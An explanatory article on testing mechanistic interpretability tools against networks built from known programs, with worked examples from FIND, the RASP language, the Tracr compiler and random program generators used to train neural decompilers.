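# Building Synthetic Algorithmic Tasks with Known Programs to Test Interpretability Tools

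## Why interpretability tools need networks whose programs are known

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their answers. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, governed by numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. The trained network does the task, but its developers have no description of its method.

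A synthetic algorithmic task is a small artificial problem with an exact rule, such as sorting a list or counting the letter x in a string. Such tasks are useful for interpretability because a researcher can write the program first and then obtain a network that runs it. The program serves as the ground truth for checking any tool's explanation of the network.

Interpretability tools return different kinds of output. A circuit finder returns the components and connections that produce a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the first network's internal values, returns features, which are directions in the space of those values that each stand for one concept. Other tools, recently ones built on language models, describe what a component does in a sentence or two, and a few try to write a whole program. None of these outputs is guaranteed to be correct. In *Understanding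 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that many extracted features may play no causal role, and that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour.

### The validation problem

If a circuit finder returns twelve components of a language model, checking whether they are the right twelve requires knowing the network's true algorithm. For an ordinary network that algorithm is unknown, which is why anyone ran the tool. *Tracr*, by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), gives this problem as a motive for compiling programs directly into weights. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts two networks for the same task. One has handcrafted weights and matches the algorithm by construction, but the other is trained, and inspecting its weights gives no indication of whether it runs the same algorithm.

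That an explanation looks right is little comfort. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate faithful explanations from merely plausible ones and list several "interpretability illusions", convincing readings of a network that later turned out false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to a worse case: several standard kinds of analysis, causal ones included, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing at all. (The title recalls a brain-imaging study in which the usual statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

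Researchers have often tested interpretability tools against explanations worked out by human experts. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, call circuits obtained this way "expensive and possibly unreliable". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found evidence of unreliability when they re-examined a component of the small language model Pythia-160M that earlier work had described as attending to the previous word. Over 150 passages of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A test that treated the published label as correct would have penalized a tool for disagreeing with it.

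Checking the tool with a further test leaves the problem of checking that test. Several competing tests of a proposed circuit exist, and they can give different results on the same network. Gupta and colleagues point out that some circuits already known to be true are needed to find out which test separates true circuits from false ones.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the example below, single digits) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. This running vector is the residual stream. It works as a memory: each layer reads from it and adds a result to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling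 step, Barez and colleagues write the update as

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The first term added, Attn, is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted average of information from them to the stream. The second term comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which computes a nonlinear function of the stream at each position separately. An MLP can act as a lookup table, such as one that maps two digits to their sum.

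Each part of the network adds its own term to a sum, so an experimenter can change one term and see how the output changes. Ablating a part means knocking it out, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the network still does the task. The whole network always passes this test, so a circuit that passes may still include many parts that are irrelevant to the behaviour.

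### Adding three numbers in two ways

Different programs can add three numbers modulo 5. The inputs a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 5. One program computes a+b and then adds c, while another computes b+c and then adds a. They give the same answer on all 125 possible inputs because the grouping of terms doesn't change a sum. Programs that agree on every permitted input are functionally equivalent, and testing only their inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them.

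Inside a transformer, the programs (a+b)+c and a+(b+c) could look different. Suppose the digits a, b and c are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the network outputs the answer at position 3. To run (a+b)+c, a head in the first layer copies a to position 2, where the MLP looks up a+b. In the second layer, a head copies that sum to position 3, and the MLP adds c. To run a+(b+c), a head in the first layer copies b to position 3, where the MLP looks up b+c. In the second layer, a head copies a to position 3, and the MLP adds it to the sum. The two networks use the same number of heads and MLPs and give the same answers, but the first computes a+b at position 2 as its intermediate value, while the second computes b+c at position 3.

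So "the right answer" about a network can mean four separate things. The table sets them out for a network that runs (a+b)+c.

| Ground truth about | In the example | Tools it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output is a+b+c modulo 5 on all 125 inputs | Tools that describe the overall task |
| Algorithm | First a+b, then that result plus c | Tools that return a program or a diagram of its steps |
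| Location | The first-layer head and MLP, acting at position 2, produce a+b; the second-layer head and MLP, acting at position 3, finish the sum | Circuit finders |
| Features | The directions in the residual stream at position 2 that stand for a+b = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sparse autoencoders and other feature extractors |

Testing a tool that describes each component of a network requires knowing both the algorithm and where each step happens, because each description matches a component to a step. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 84 small circuits with 163 annotated components, and they scored descriptions of the whole task separately from descriptions of the parts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the descriptions, 83% of the task descriptions were correct, while the component descriptions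 scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales are different, so the scores can only be compared roughly, but a tool can evidently be right about what a network does and still be vague about how the network does it.

Having one kind of ground truth does not supply the rest. A builder may know that an MLP computes a+b but not which directions in its output encode the five values, if those directions were learned in training. Gupta and colleagues know the circuit of every network in their collection, but they left feature extractors out of their comparison because each network does a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Feature extractors are meant to deal with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

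### The interchange intervention

An experiment on a network's internal values can distinguish the two ways of adding. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while replacing some internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. The same operation can be applied to a variable in a program, so the network and the program can be compared. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with the addition of three numbers. The base (1,2,3) normally gives 6. If the variable holding the sum of the first two numbers takes its value from the source (4,5,6), the program returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that follows the program should also return 12 when the experimenter swaps the matching internal vector.

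In the modulo-5 version, let the base input be (1,2,3) and the source input be (4,1,0). The normal output on the base is 1, because 1+2+3 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. On the source, a+b is 5, or 0 modulo 5. Replacing the base's a+b with this 0 and adding the base's c = 3 gives 3. The source's b+c is 1, and replacing the base's b+c with this 1 and adding the base's a = 1 gives 2. Suppose a tool reports that the vector at some location holds b+c. The experimenter replaces that vector in the base run with the one from the source run, and the network outputs 3. The report is wrong, because the output would have been 2 if the vector held b+c, even though a program that computes b+c and then adds a predicts all 125 ordinary outputs correctly.

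One pair of inputs does not prove the rival claim, however. A location that holds c alone would also give 3 here (1 + 2 + 0), and one that holds a+c would give 1, the same as a location with no influence. Changing the source to (4,1,2) separates a+b from c alone, because a+b still gives 3 while c alone now gives 0. The predictions for a+b and b+c coincide on exactly a fifth of the 125 × 125 = 15,625 ordered pairs of base and source, so a modest random sample is enough to tell those two apart.

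Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the network and the program give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two truth values and answers correctly on all four combinations. The proposed program has two internal variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The network and the program give different outputs on six of them, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

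Researchers do apply this test to ordinary networks, but they must supply a list of candidate programs, and nothing guarantees that the true one is on it. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small until it added three numbers without error, then tested each layer for each pairwise sum. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairs, but in the middle layers it fitted only in part. A partial fit might mean that the network does different things on different inputs, as Pîslar and colleagues conclude, that the search missed the right location, or that the network uses a method nobody wrote down. The last possibility is plausible for arithmetic, since Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition using a Fourier transform, a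 strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. When the builder has put the program in and checked that the network follows it, a poor score is evidence against the tool.

### Why generate many tasks

Researchers could in principle test interpretability tools on a handful of carefully studied circuits, and for some years they had to, but one problem is that so few comparisons can easily mislead by chance. If two tools are equally good and ties are impossible, one or the other will still win all four of four comparisons one time in eight. With sixteen independent tasks, one or the other will win thirteen or more by chance only about 2% of the time. Gupta and colleagues used sixteen generated circuits in their main comparison, enough to show that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did better than a version of subnetwork probing that learns which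 components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work had left unclear which was better. The chance calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, and sixteen programs that all begin by counting the same letter provide closer to one task's worth of evidence than sixteen.

Difficulty is also hard to control with circuits found in existing models. In the published analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected, circuits range from the 8 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to predict acronyms to the 64 that the much larger LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The model, the task and the size of the circuit all differ between the two, so a tool that fails on the second could be failing because of any of them. A builder who generates programs can lengthen the sum from three numbers to six without changing anything else.

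A circuit's fame can also make it a worse test. The best-known circuit in the field handles indirect object identification, such as working out that if Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to someone, that someone is Mary. Developers have tried their tools on it so often that a method may suit this circuit and few others. A more direct danger is that a tool built on a language model may recall the circuit from its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their own system, about the circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their functions, without running an experiment. The system probably didn't rely on memory alone, since its accuracy dropped when they scrambled the experimental results heavily enough. Still, a score on that circuit is hard to interpret, and Khan and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for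 this reason. Any fixed public set of programs will eventually end up in training data too, so generated programs are safer mainly because a builder can always make new ones.

The builder first chooses a library of simple operations and the rules for joining them, samples programs from it, and discards those that are trivial or duplicate one another. The builder then makes a network for each program, either by compiling the program or by training a network to follow it, and intervenes on the network to check that it does follow the program. Next, the builder gives the tool the network without the program and compares the tool's output with the kind of ground truth that the output describes. The builder repeats this over enough programs, of graded difficulty, to find where the tool begins to fail.

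## Choosing the building blocks and the rules for combining them

A primitive is an operation that the builder treats as a single step, such as reversing a string or averaging over earlier positions. To add one to a library, the builder specifies its inputs and outputs, its parameters, and what may come before or after it. "Replace one letter with another" takes a string, returns a string and has two parameters, the old letter and the new one. It can follow any other string operation because its input and output are both strings. An operation that maps a country to its capital can come before one that maps a city to its time zone, but not before one that maps a gemstone to its colour.

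Changing parameters is an easy way to get more functions, but it adds little variety. If a and b in the linear function ax + b can be any whole number from −30 to 30, there are 61 × 61 = 3,721 versions, and a tool that can fit a straight line will recover all of them. More varied behaviour has to come from new primitives and the rules for joining them.

The choice of library also determines which kinds of ground truth a test can use. FIND, a benchmark of small functions, is suited to testing descriptions of behaviour. The operations in RASP, a programming language, correspond to the parts of a transformer, so RASP programs can also test claims about inner steps.

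### The functions in FIND

*FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description; Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,275 functions, each in its own Python script. A tool can run a script on inputs of its choice but cannot read the code. It must describe the function in words and, if the function works on numbers or strings, write code that reproduces it.

A thousand of the functions take a number and return a number. Of these, 85% are atomic, meaning they consist of one primitive, such as a line, an absolute value, a square root, a reciprocal or a sine wave. Each gets a random scale and offset, both whole numbers from −30 to 30. The other 15% are compositions, which add or multiply two functions, as in (ax + b) + |x|. To keep the results from becoming too complicated, Schwettmann and colleagues allow only nine kinds of function in compositions: linear, polynomial, step, constant,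 ceiling, floor, rectangle, square wave and ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The list excludes square roots and reciprocals, which are undefined for some inputs.

Another thousand functions take a string and return a string. The proportions are reversed here, with 30% atomic functions and 70% compositions. The primitives include reversing, capitalizing, replacing a letter, and moving the last letter one place along the alphabet, which turns "abc" into "abd". A string composition feeds the output of one function into the next. Shifting the last letter of "apple" gives "applf", and reversing that gives "flppa". Reversing "apple" first and then shifting the last letter gives "elppb".

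The benchmark uses "composition" in two senses. In a numeric composition, both functions take the original input, and neither receives the other's output. In a string composition, the second function receives only the first function's output, so there is an intermediate value and the order of the functions can matter. A tool that handles numeric compositions well may still be unable to separate the steps in a string composition.

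Both kinds of joining can produce a function whose behavior doesn't reveal its parts. The sum of 3x + 2 and x − 5 is functionally equivalent to the single line 4x − 3, so a tool that reports 4x − 3 should be scored as fully correct. With strings, converting "apple" to upper case and then replacing lower-case a with b gives "APPLE", because no lower-case a is left to replace. FIND excludes pairs of string functions that return the original input, such as reversing twice, but that rule alone would not exclude a pair in which only one step has no effect.

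Two different chains can also give the same output on a badly chosen input. Reversing "apple" and then replacing a with b gives "elppb", and so does reversing it and then shifting the last letter forward by one. On "banana", however, the first chain returns "bnbnbb" and the second returns "ananac".

The remaining 275 functions work on words and imitate what researchers have found inside language models. Of these, 140 score how closely a word relates to a concept, such as winter sports or Greek mythology, much as a single neuron might respond to one topic. Another 60 respond to either of two concepts, because real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The last 75 apply a factual relation, such as country to capital or gemstone to colour. Schwettmann and colleagues made three versions of each of 25 relations, one plain and two with exceptions.

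### Noise, corruption and approximation

Clean formulas are easier to recover than anything in a trained network, so FIND adds three complications to its numeric functions, each applied to 15% of the functions. The builder sets each complication separately, so they can see which one makes a tool fail.

Observation noise adds a random number to the output. The function 2x + 5 returns 25 when x is 10, but with noise a tool might get 24.1 on one run and 26.3 on the next. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error. If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, the average of 16 readings has a standard error of 0.5. Schwettmann and colleagues draw the noise from a normal, uniform or Poisson distribution, partly to test whether a tool can tell them apart. Poisson noise is never negative, so averaging gives the function plus the mean of the noise, and a tool that doesn't account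 for this will report the wrong offset.

To corrupt a function, the builder picks an interval, either 5 to 20 units long or unbounded on one side, and replaces the outputs inside or outside it with values very close to the function's mean. For example, 2x + 5 has a mean of 5 over an input range centred on zero. If the corrupted interval runs from 40 to 52, the function returns about 5 there instead of the usual 85 to 109. The tool has to report where the interval begins and ends.

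Short intervals are easy to miss. Tools may test values from −128 to 128, so they would need about fifty queries, spaced no more than 5 apart, to be sure of hitting an interval 5 units long. The word-level relations have similar exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America, and the GPT-4 agent tested on FIND almost always missed them. Some numeric corruptions are nearly undetectable by any tool. A constant function's mean equals its value, so overwriting an interval with that mean changes almost nothing. A builder who copies this rule should exclude constant functions.

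Approximation replaces the formula with a small neural network, a two-layer MLP with ReLU units, trained to imitate it on 10,000 points between −100 and 100. The network's output is made of straight segments joined end to end, so it can reproduce a line exactly, but it turns a sine wave into a series of short straight lines and a step into a steep slope. Training does not constrain the network beyond 100, although tools may query values up to 128. The builder therefore has to decide whether the formula or the network's actual outputs count as the correct answer. The two may disagree most at the ends of the range, and a tool should not lose marks for correctly reporting the network's outputs there.

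FIND treats these networks as black boxes, like its other functions. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that a later version could let tools inspect the activations and weights, which would make the test more like most interpretability work.

### Functions played by a language model

No short formula says how closely "garden" is related to botany. For the word-level functions, FIND therefore uses Vicuna-13B, an open language model, with a prompt that tells it which rule to follow. For a concept, the prompt asks Vicuna to return 1 if the input word is related and 0 if it is not. The function's output is the probability of 1 relative to the two permitted answers,

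$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the weights that Vicuna gives to the two digits. An output of 0.98 means that Vicuna strongly favours "related".

To check that Vicuna responds to each concept as intended, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten related words per concept from people and drew ten distractors from the lists for other concepts. Across the 140 concepts, the related words scored 0.85 on average and the distractors 0.08. These scores measure the average strength of Vicuna's response, so 0.85 is not an accuracy rate.

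Average scores vary widely between concepts. Words related to marine biology scored 0.996 and its distractors 0.059, but words related to hiking averaged only 0.384. For five of the 140 concepts, including lighthouses and proteins, the related words averaged below 0.5. The distractors for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.708, presumably because almost anything can pass as an example of it. Related words still scored higher on average than distractors for all 140 concepts, so a tool that compares words with one another can use these scores, but a tool that counts every score above 0.5 as a yes will make mistakes on some concepts.

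Random distractors are also an easy test, because few of them are near the boundary of the concept. In one published run on the concept "road transport", car and bus scored about 0.98 and motorcycle 0.95, but scooter scored 0.54 and bicycle 0.41. "Motor vehicles on roads" would describe these outputs better than the official label. Because the label describes what the builder intended rather than what the function does, scoring descriptions against it can penalize an accurate tool, as with the published label for the Pythia component.

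This kind of error is worse than the noise added to numeric functions because a tool cannot average it away. FIND runs Vicuna at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable answer, so asking about "bicycle" again should give the same low score. The tool also cannot detect the error, since its only evidence about the function is what Vicuna returns.

Factual relations have the same weakness. Vicuna gave the correct answer 91.2% of the time on average, with ten inputs per function. If mistakes were independent, a tool that made ten queries would get ten correct answers only about 40% of the time. Mistakes are especially troublesome when the tool is supposed to find exceptions, because a wrong "undefined" for one country looks like a small exception the builder added on purpose. Chaining two relations, such as country to capital and then city to time zone, would reduce accuracy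 to about 83%, which is a reason to keep such functions to a single step.

A builder can repair the behavioural ground truth by running Vicuna once over a fixed vocabulary and storing the results in a table. The table then defines the function, so anyone can check a description against it exactly. The builder could also drop concepts with weak or overlapping scores. Neither repair supplies ground truth about the algorithm, because nobody knows how Vicuna computes its results, such as its uncertain classification of a bicycle as road transport.

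### RASP, a language built from transformer parts

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, has far fewer primitives than FIND. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that every RASP program follows the same restrictions on information flow as a transformer. Every value is either a sequence as long as the input or a square grid with one row and one column per position.

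Two sequences are available at the start. `tokens` is the input, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Element-wise operations act on each position separately. Multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, and comparing `tokens` with "l" gives false, false, true, true, false. These operations can also combine two sequences position by position, but they cannot move information from one position to another.

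Moving information takes a pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys k, a sequence of queries q and a condition p, and produces a grid called a selector. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the condition holds for key j and query i, and 0 otherwise. Row i thus lists the positions from which position i will read. `aggregate` takes the selector S and a sequence of values v, and averages the selected values in each row:

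$$\text{aggregate}(S, v)_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}.$$

If a row selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value, usually 0. If the row selects one position, `aggregate` copies the value at that position, which also works for letters.

`selector_width` counts the selected positions in each row. With a selector that matches equal tokens, its output for "hello" is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs. An attention head computes averages, so it cannot count directly. The usual workaround is to put a marker at the start of the input and give it the value 1, with 0 everywhere else. A row that selects the marker and w ordinary positions then has an average of 1/(w + 1), and an element-wise step recovers w by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1. For the letter l in "hello", the average is 1/3, and 3 − 1 = 2.

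### Tracing a three-line program

The program `frac_prevs` computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1. The second makes a selector in which each position reads from itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over those positions. The table traces the program on the input x, a, c, x, b.

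| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x | b |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions selected by `prevs` | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 2/5 |

Each line has a counterpart in a transformer. An MLP does the element-wise comparison, the selector is a head's attention pattern, and selecting and aggregating together make up the head. `tokens` and `indices` correspond to the token and position information that the transformer receives, and later sequences correspond to the contents of the residual stream. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) lists the same matches and calls them "rough functional correspondences". A compiler can make them exact by turning each line into weights.

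The `frac_prevs` program can become a building block. Weiss and colleagues check whether brackets balance by running it once for opening brackets and once for closing ones, then subtracting the closing fraction from the opening fraction at each position. For the input "())", the opening fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and the closing fractions are 0, 1/2, 2/3, so the differences are 1, 0, −1/3. The third difference is negative because the last bracket closes one that was never opened.

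### Types and joining rules in RASP

RASP programs grow by chaining, since any sequence can be the input to the next operation. But the number of lines doesn't reliably indicate the size of the resulting circuit. Lindner and colleagues' compiler combines consecutive element-wise operations into one, so a builder who wants a deeper network has to put a `select` and `aggregate` between them. Attention heads can also merge. The two uses of `frac_prevs` in the bracket program share a selector, and Weiss and colleagues note that one head can compute both averages. The ground truth about location has to list both for that head, or a correct description will be marked wrong.

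Some operations that look primitive take several steps. Reversing a sequence requires its length, because position i reads from position length − i − 1. Weiss and colleagues list length among the built-in sequences but compute it with an attention head. In the Python version of RASP that DeepMind published with the compiler, the programmer has to construct length. A tool that finds two heads in a "reverse" network is therefore correct, even though the program seems to use only one selection.

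Compiling RASP requires stricter types than the original language did. Lindner and colleagues require every sequence to be either categorical or numerical. A categorical sequence gets one dimension of the residual stream for each value it can take, while a numerical sequence is encoded as a magnitude along a single dimension. `frac_prevs` can take 11 different values over inputs of five tokens, so it would need 11 dimensions if categorical but only one if numerical.

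A variable's type restricts which operations can use it. `is_x` has to be numerical because the program averages it, and categorical values such as the letters a and c have no meaningful average. Keys and queries have to be categorical in this compiler, so a program that looked for positions with equal values of `frac_prevs` would first have to convert the fractions into categories.

Lindner and colleagues also forbid joining selectors with "and" or "or", which Weiss and colleagues allow. A selector such as "same letter and same count" can draw on four sequences, while an attention head compares one set of keys with one set of queries. The programmer can get around this by pairing up the sequences beforehand, but each possible pair needs its own dimension, so 10 possible letters and 5 possible counts take 50 dimensions. Sometimes the programmer can avoid these extra dimensions. For example,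 a program that sorts a list with repeated numbers can break the ties by adding a tiny multiple of the position to each number. It can then use the selector "smaller" instead of "smaller, or equal and earlier".

The rules must also cover empty rows, where a selector picks no positions. A real head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the compiled networks put the weight for these rows on the marker at the start of the input.

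Small changes to the library alter which programs are possible and how hard they seem. A variant in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) prevents selectors from choosing later positions by default and can take the maximum of the selected values as well as their mean. It also truncates means to whole numbers, so the three lines of `frac_prevs` would return 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 on the example above. Weiss and colleagues consider adding an operation that picks the best-scoring of the selected positions. With it, their program for matching two types of bracket takes three layers instead of the four needed in ordinary RASP, so the number of layers measures a task's difficulty only relative to a particular library.

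### What each library is good for

FIND suits tools that summarize behaviour, particularly those that assign a phrase to a neuron or component. Its functions cover world knowledge and vague concepts, which are common in language models and almost impossible to write in RASP. Its known answers are short enough for people to read and check. But the only networks behind its functions are the small MLPs and Vicuna, and the tool cannot look inside either, so FIND cannot test claims about where a step happens. Schwettmann and colleagues present FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for explaining real models.

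With RASP, the builder knows the intermediate values and which part of a transformer should produce each one. Khan and colleagues used this to label the components in their benchmark with five roles. In the network for `frac_prevs`, the MLP that marks each x is an "indicator" and the head that averages the marks is an "aggregator". The other roles are "router", "mapper" and "combiner". The mix of programs made the roles very uneven, with 72 mappers and only 11 routers among the 163 components. The totals suggest that aggregators and routers are all attention heads and that the rest are MLPs. If so, a tool that called every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would get 64% of the labels right without running an experiment. A builder can prevent this by choosing primitives and programs so that no role dominates.

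The tradeoff is some loss of realism. RASP's selectors are all-or-nothing, while real attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Its programs also return definite answers. Lindner and colleagues point out that components of real language models often just raise or lower the probability of certain next words, which RASP cannot express.

Some of FIND's complications carry over to RASP. Element-wise operations can include conditions, so one more line can make `frac_prevs` return 0 from position 3 onwards, changing the example's output to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0. The builder knows the exception and which step introduces it, so they can use the same network to test both a description of the behaviour and a claim about which component is responsible. Compiled networks already include approximation, because the compiler uses straight segments to approximate numerical functions in the MLPs.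 RASP is deterministic, so a builder who wants random noise must add it to the network from outside the program.

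## Sampling varied programs and removing trivial ones

A library and its joining rules determine which programs are possible, but the builder still has to draw a sample from them. A careless sample is full of programs that ignore their input, undo their own steps or duplicate one another. A typical generator works like this:

1. Put the program's inputs into a pool of available values. Pick a primitive at random, fill each of its arguments with a pool value of the right type, and add the result to the pool. After enough steps, choose one value as the output and delete every step that does not feed into it. What remains is a graph, with primitives as nodes and arrows showing where each one gets its arguments.
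2. Run the program on a fixed set of test inputs. Reject it if it crashes, gives undefined values or returns the same output every time.
3. Compare its outputs with those of the programs already kept. If two programs agree on every test input, keep the shorter one.
4. Measure the difficulty of the remaining programs, and adjust the mix if nearly all of them are easy.
5. Divide the programs into a development set, which a tool's makers may use to train and tune it, and a held-out set for the final score.

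### Counting two-step programs modulo 5

This example uses the numbers 0 to 4, with arithmetic modulo 5, and a library of four primitives: x+1, x+2, 2x and 4x. Each primitive takes one number and returns one number, so it can follow any primitive, including itself, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 two-step chains. The table gives the function each chain computes.

| First step | then x+1 | then x+2 | then 2x | then 4x |
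|---|---|---|---|---|
| x+1 | x+2 | x+3 | 2x+2 | 4x+4 |
| x+2 | x+3 | x+4 | 2x+4 | 4x+3 |
| 2x | 2x+1 | 2x+2 | 4x | 3x |
| 4x | 4x+1 | 4x+2 | 3x | x |

The 16 chains compute only 13 distinct functions, because x+3, 2x+2 and 3x each appear twice. One of the 13 is the identity, x, because multiplying by 4 twice multiplies by 16, which is 1 modulo 5. Two more, x+2 and 4x, are already single primitives in the library. That leaves 10 functions that need two steps.

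The two chains for 2x+2 modulo 5 are "add 1, then double" and "double, then add 2". Both return 2, 4, 1, 3, 0 on the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, but their intermediate values differ. Starting from 3, adding 1 gives 4, while doubling gives 1, and both chains then return 3. They should count as one task in a test of behaviour, but testing whether a tool can tell two algorithms apart inside a network requires both, labelled as a pair.

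A generator can find such duplicates without any algebra by storing each program's list of outputs on the test inputs as a fingerprint. With too few test inputs, different functions can share a fingerprint. If the only test input were 0, there could be at most five fingerprints, and the generator would discard at least eight of the 13 functions. Any two inputs are enough here, because two different functions of the form ax+b agree on at most one input modulo 5.

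Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), a system that writes short list-processing programs from examples, treats two programs as equivalent if they behave identically on random or carefully chosen inputs. This shortcut never keeps two copies of one function, but it can throw away a function that differs from another only on rare inputs. If two programs differ on one input in 1,000, 1,000 random tests will miss the difference 37% of the time. Choosing inputs deliberately helps. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) worked with Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. They discarded any set of five inputs that crashed the program or left one of its branches unused.

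In this library, lengthening the chains soon stops producing harder tasks. Of the 64 three-step chains, only 16 compute a function that no shorter chain can, and those 16 cover just five functions: 2x+3, 3x+1, 3x+2, 3x+3 and 3x+4. Chains of up to three steps therefore compute all 20 functions of the form ax+b in which a is not zero, so every four-step chain duplicates a shorter one. Even a ten-step chain labelled "very hard" would be a task that needs at most three steps. Getting harder tasks requires a larger range of numbers or different kinds of primitives.

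### Random RASP programs

Researchers built the largest collections of RASP programs to train decompilers, networks that take another network's weights as input and output its program. For *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 programs and compiled each into a transformer with Tracr, Lindner and colleagues' compiler. Their generator starts with `tokens` and `indices` in the pool. It chooses among `select`, `aggregate`, `selector_width`, `Map` (which transforms one sequence element by element) and `SequenceMap` (which combines two sequences element by element), with probabilities based on how often each operation occurs in a collection of hand-written programs.

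In the first phase of sampling, values stay in the pool after use, so the pool grows. In the second phase, the generator removes each value once an operation has used it. Operations typically take several inputs and return one value, so the pool shrinks until only the program's output is left. Every earlier step feeds into that output, so there are no unused steps to delete.

Thurnherr and Riesen then run each program on test inputs and reject those that make the compiler raise an error or that fail its built-in validator, which catches programs the compiler would translate wrongly. They also reject any program that uses `SequenceMap` more than twice, because compiling it can take minutes instead of less than a second. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines. The limit on `SequenceMap` is a sensible way to save time, but it also removes programs that combine many separate calculations,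 which a benchmark might want to include.

Thurnherr and Riesen looked for duplicates by running 10,000 of the programs on 1,000 inputs. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5% had duplicate code, so comparing code alone would have missed most of the repetition. The number of distinct functions depends on how the duplicates are grouped. There could be about 7,000 if they all come in pairs, or little more than 4,000 if they fall into a few large groups.

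*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis with the same goal, samples a fixed number of operations and then prunes the program. Pruning can remove much of a random program because random programs tend to be shallow. If every primitive takes one argument, chosen uniformly from a single input and the outputs of all earlier steps, the tenth step has an average depth of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. If that step supplies the program's output, pruning will usually delete most of the other nine. To counter this, Baker gives later values a higher chance of selection and returns the value at the end of the longest path. The programs are still about 30% shorter than requested, so he keeps sampling until one is long enough.

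Baker also tries to avoid constants that make a step trivial. If the inputs are the numbers 1 to 5, the test x < 6 is always true, while x < 3 is true only for 1 and 2. He therefore draws constants from the same range as the inputs, with occasional noise. This stops working after a step or two. Once a program has added 3, the values run from 4 to 8, so x < 3 is always false and x < 6 is no longer trivial. Baker says that tracking each variable's range would have been better, and he reports that the outputs of his longer programs in particular tend to hardly vary.

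One of the thesis's two sample programs has eight lines that all feed into the output, so pruning leaves it intact. But its second line subtracts `tokens` from itself, which gives 0 everywhere, and no other line uses `tokens`, so the output is the same for every input of a given length. Such programs did little harm to Baker's project, which aimed to recover the individual lines from the weights. This one would be worthless for testing a tool that describes behaviour, though, and running it on a few inputs would have revealed the problem.

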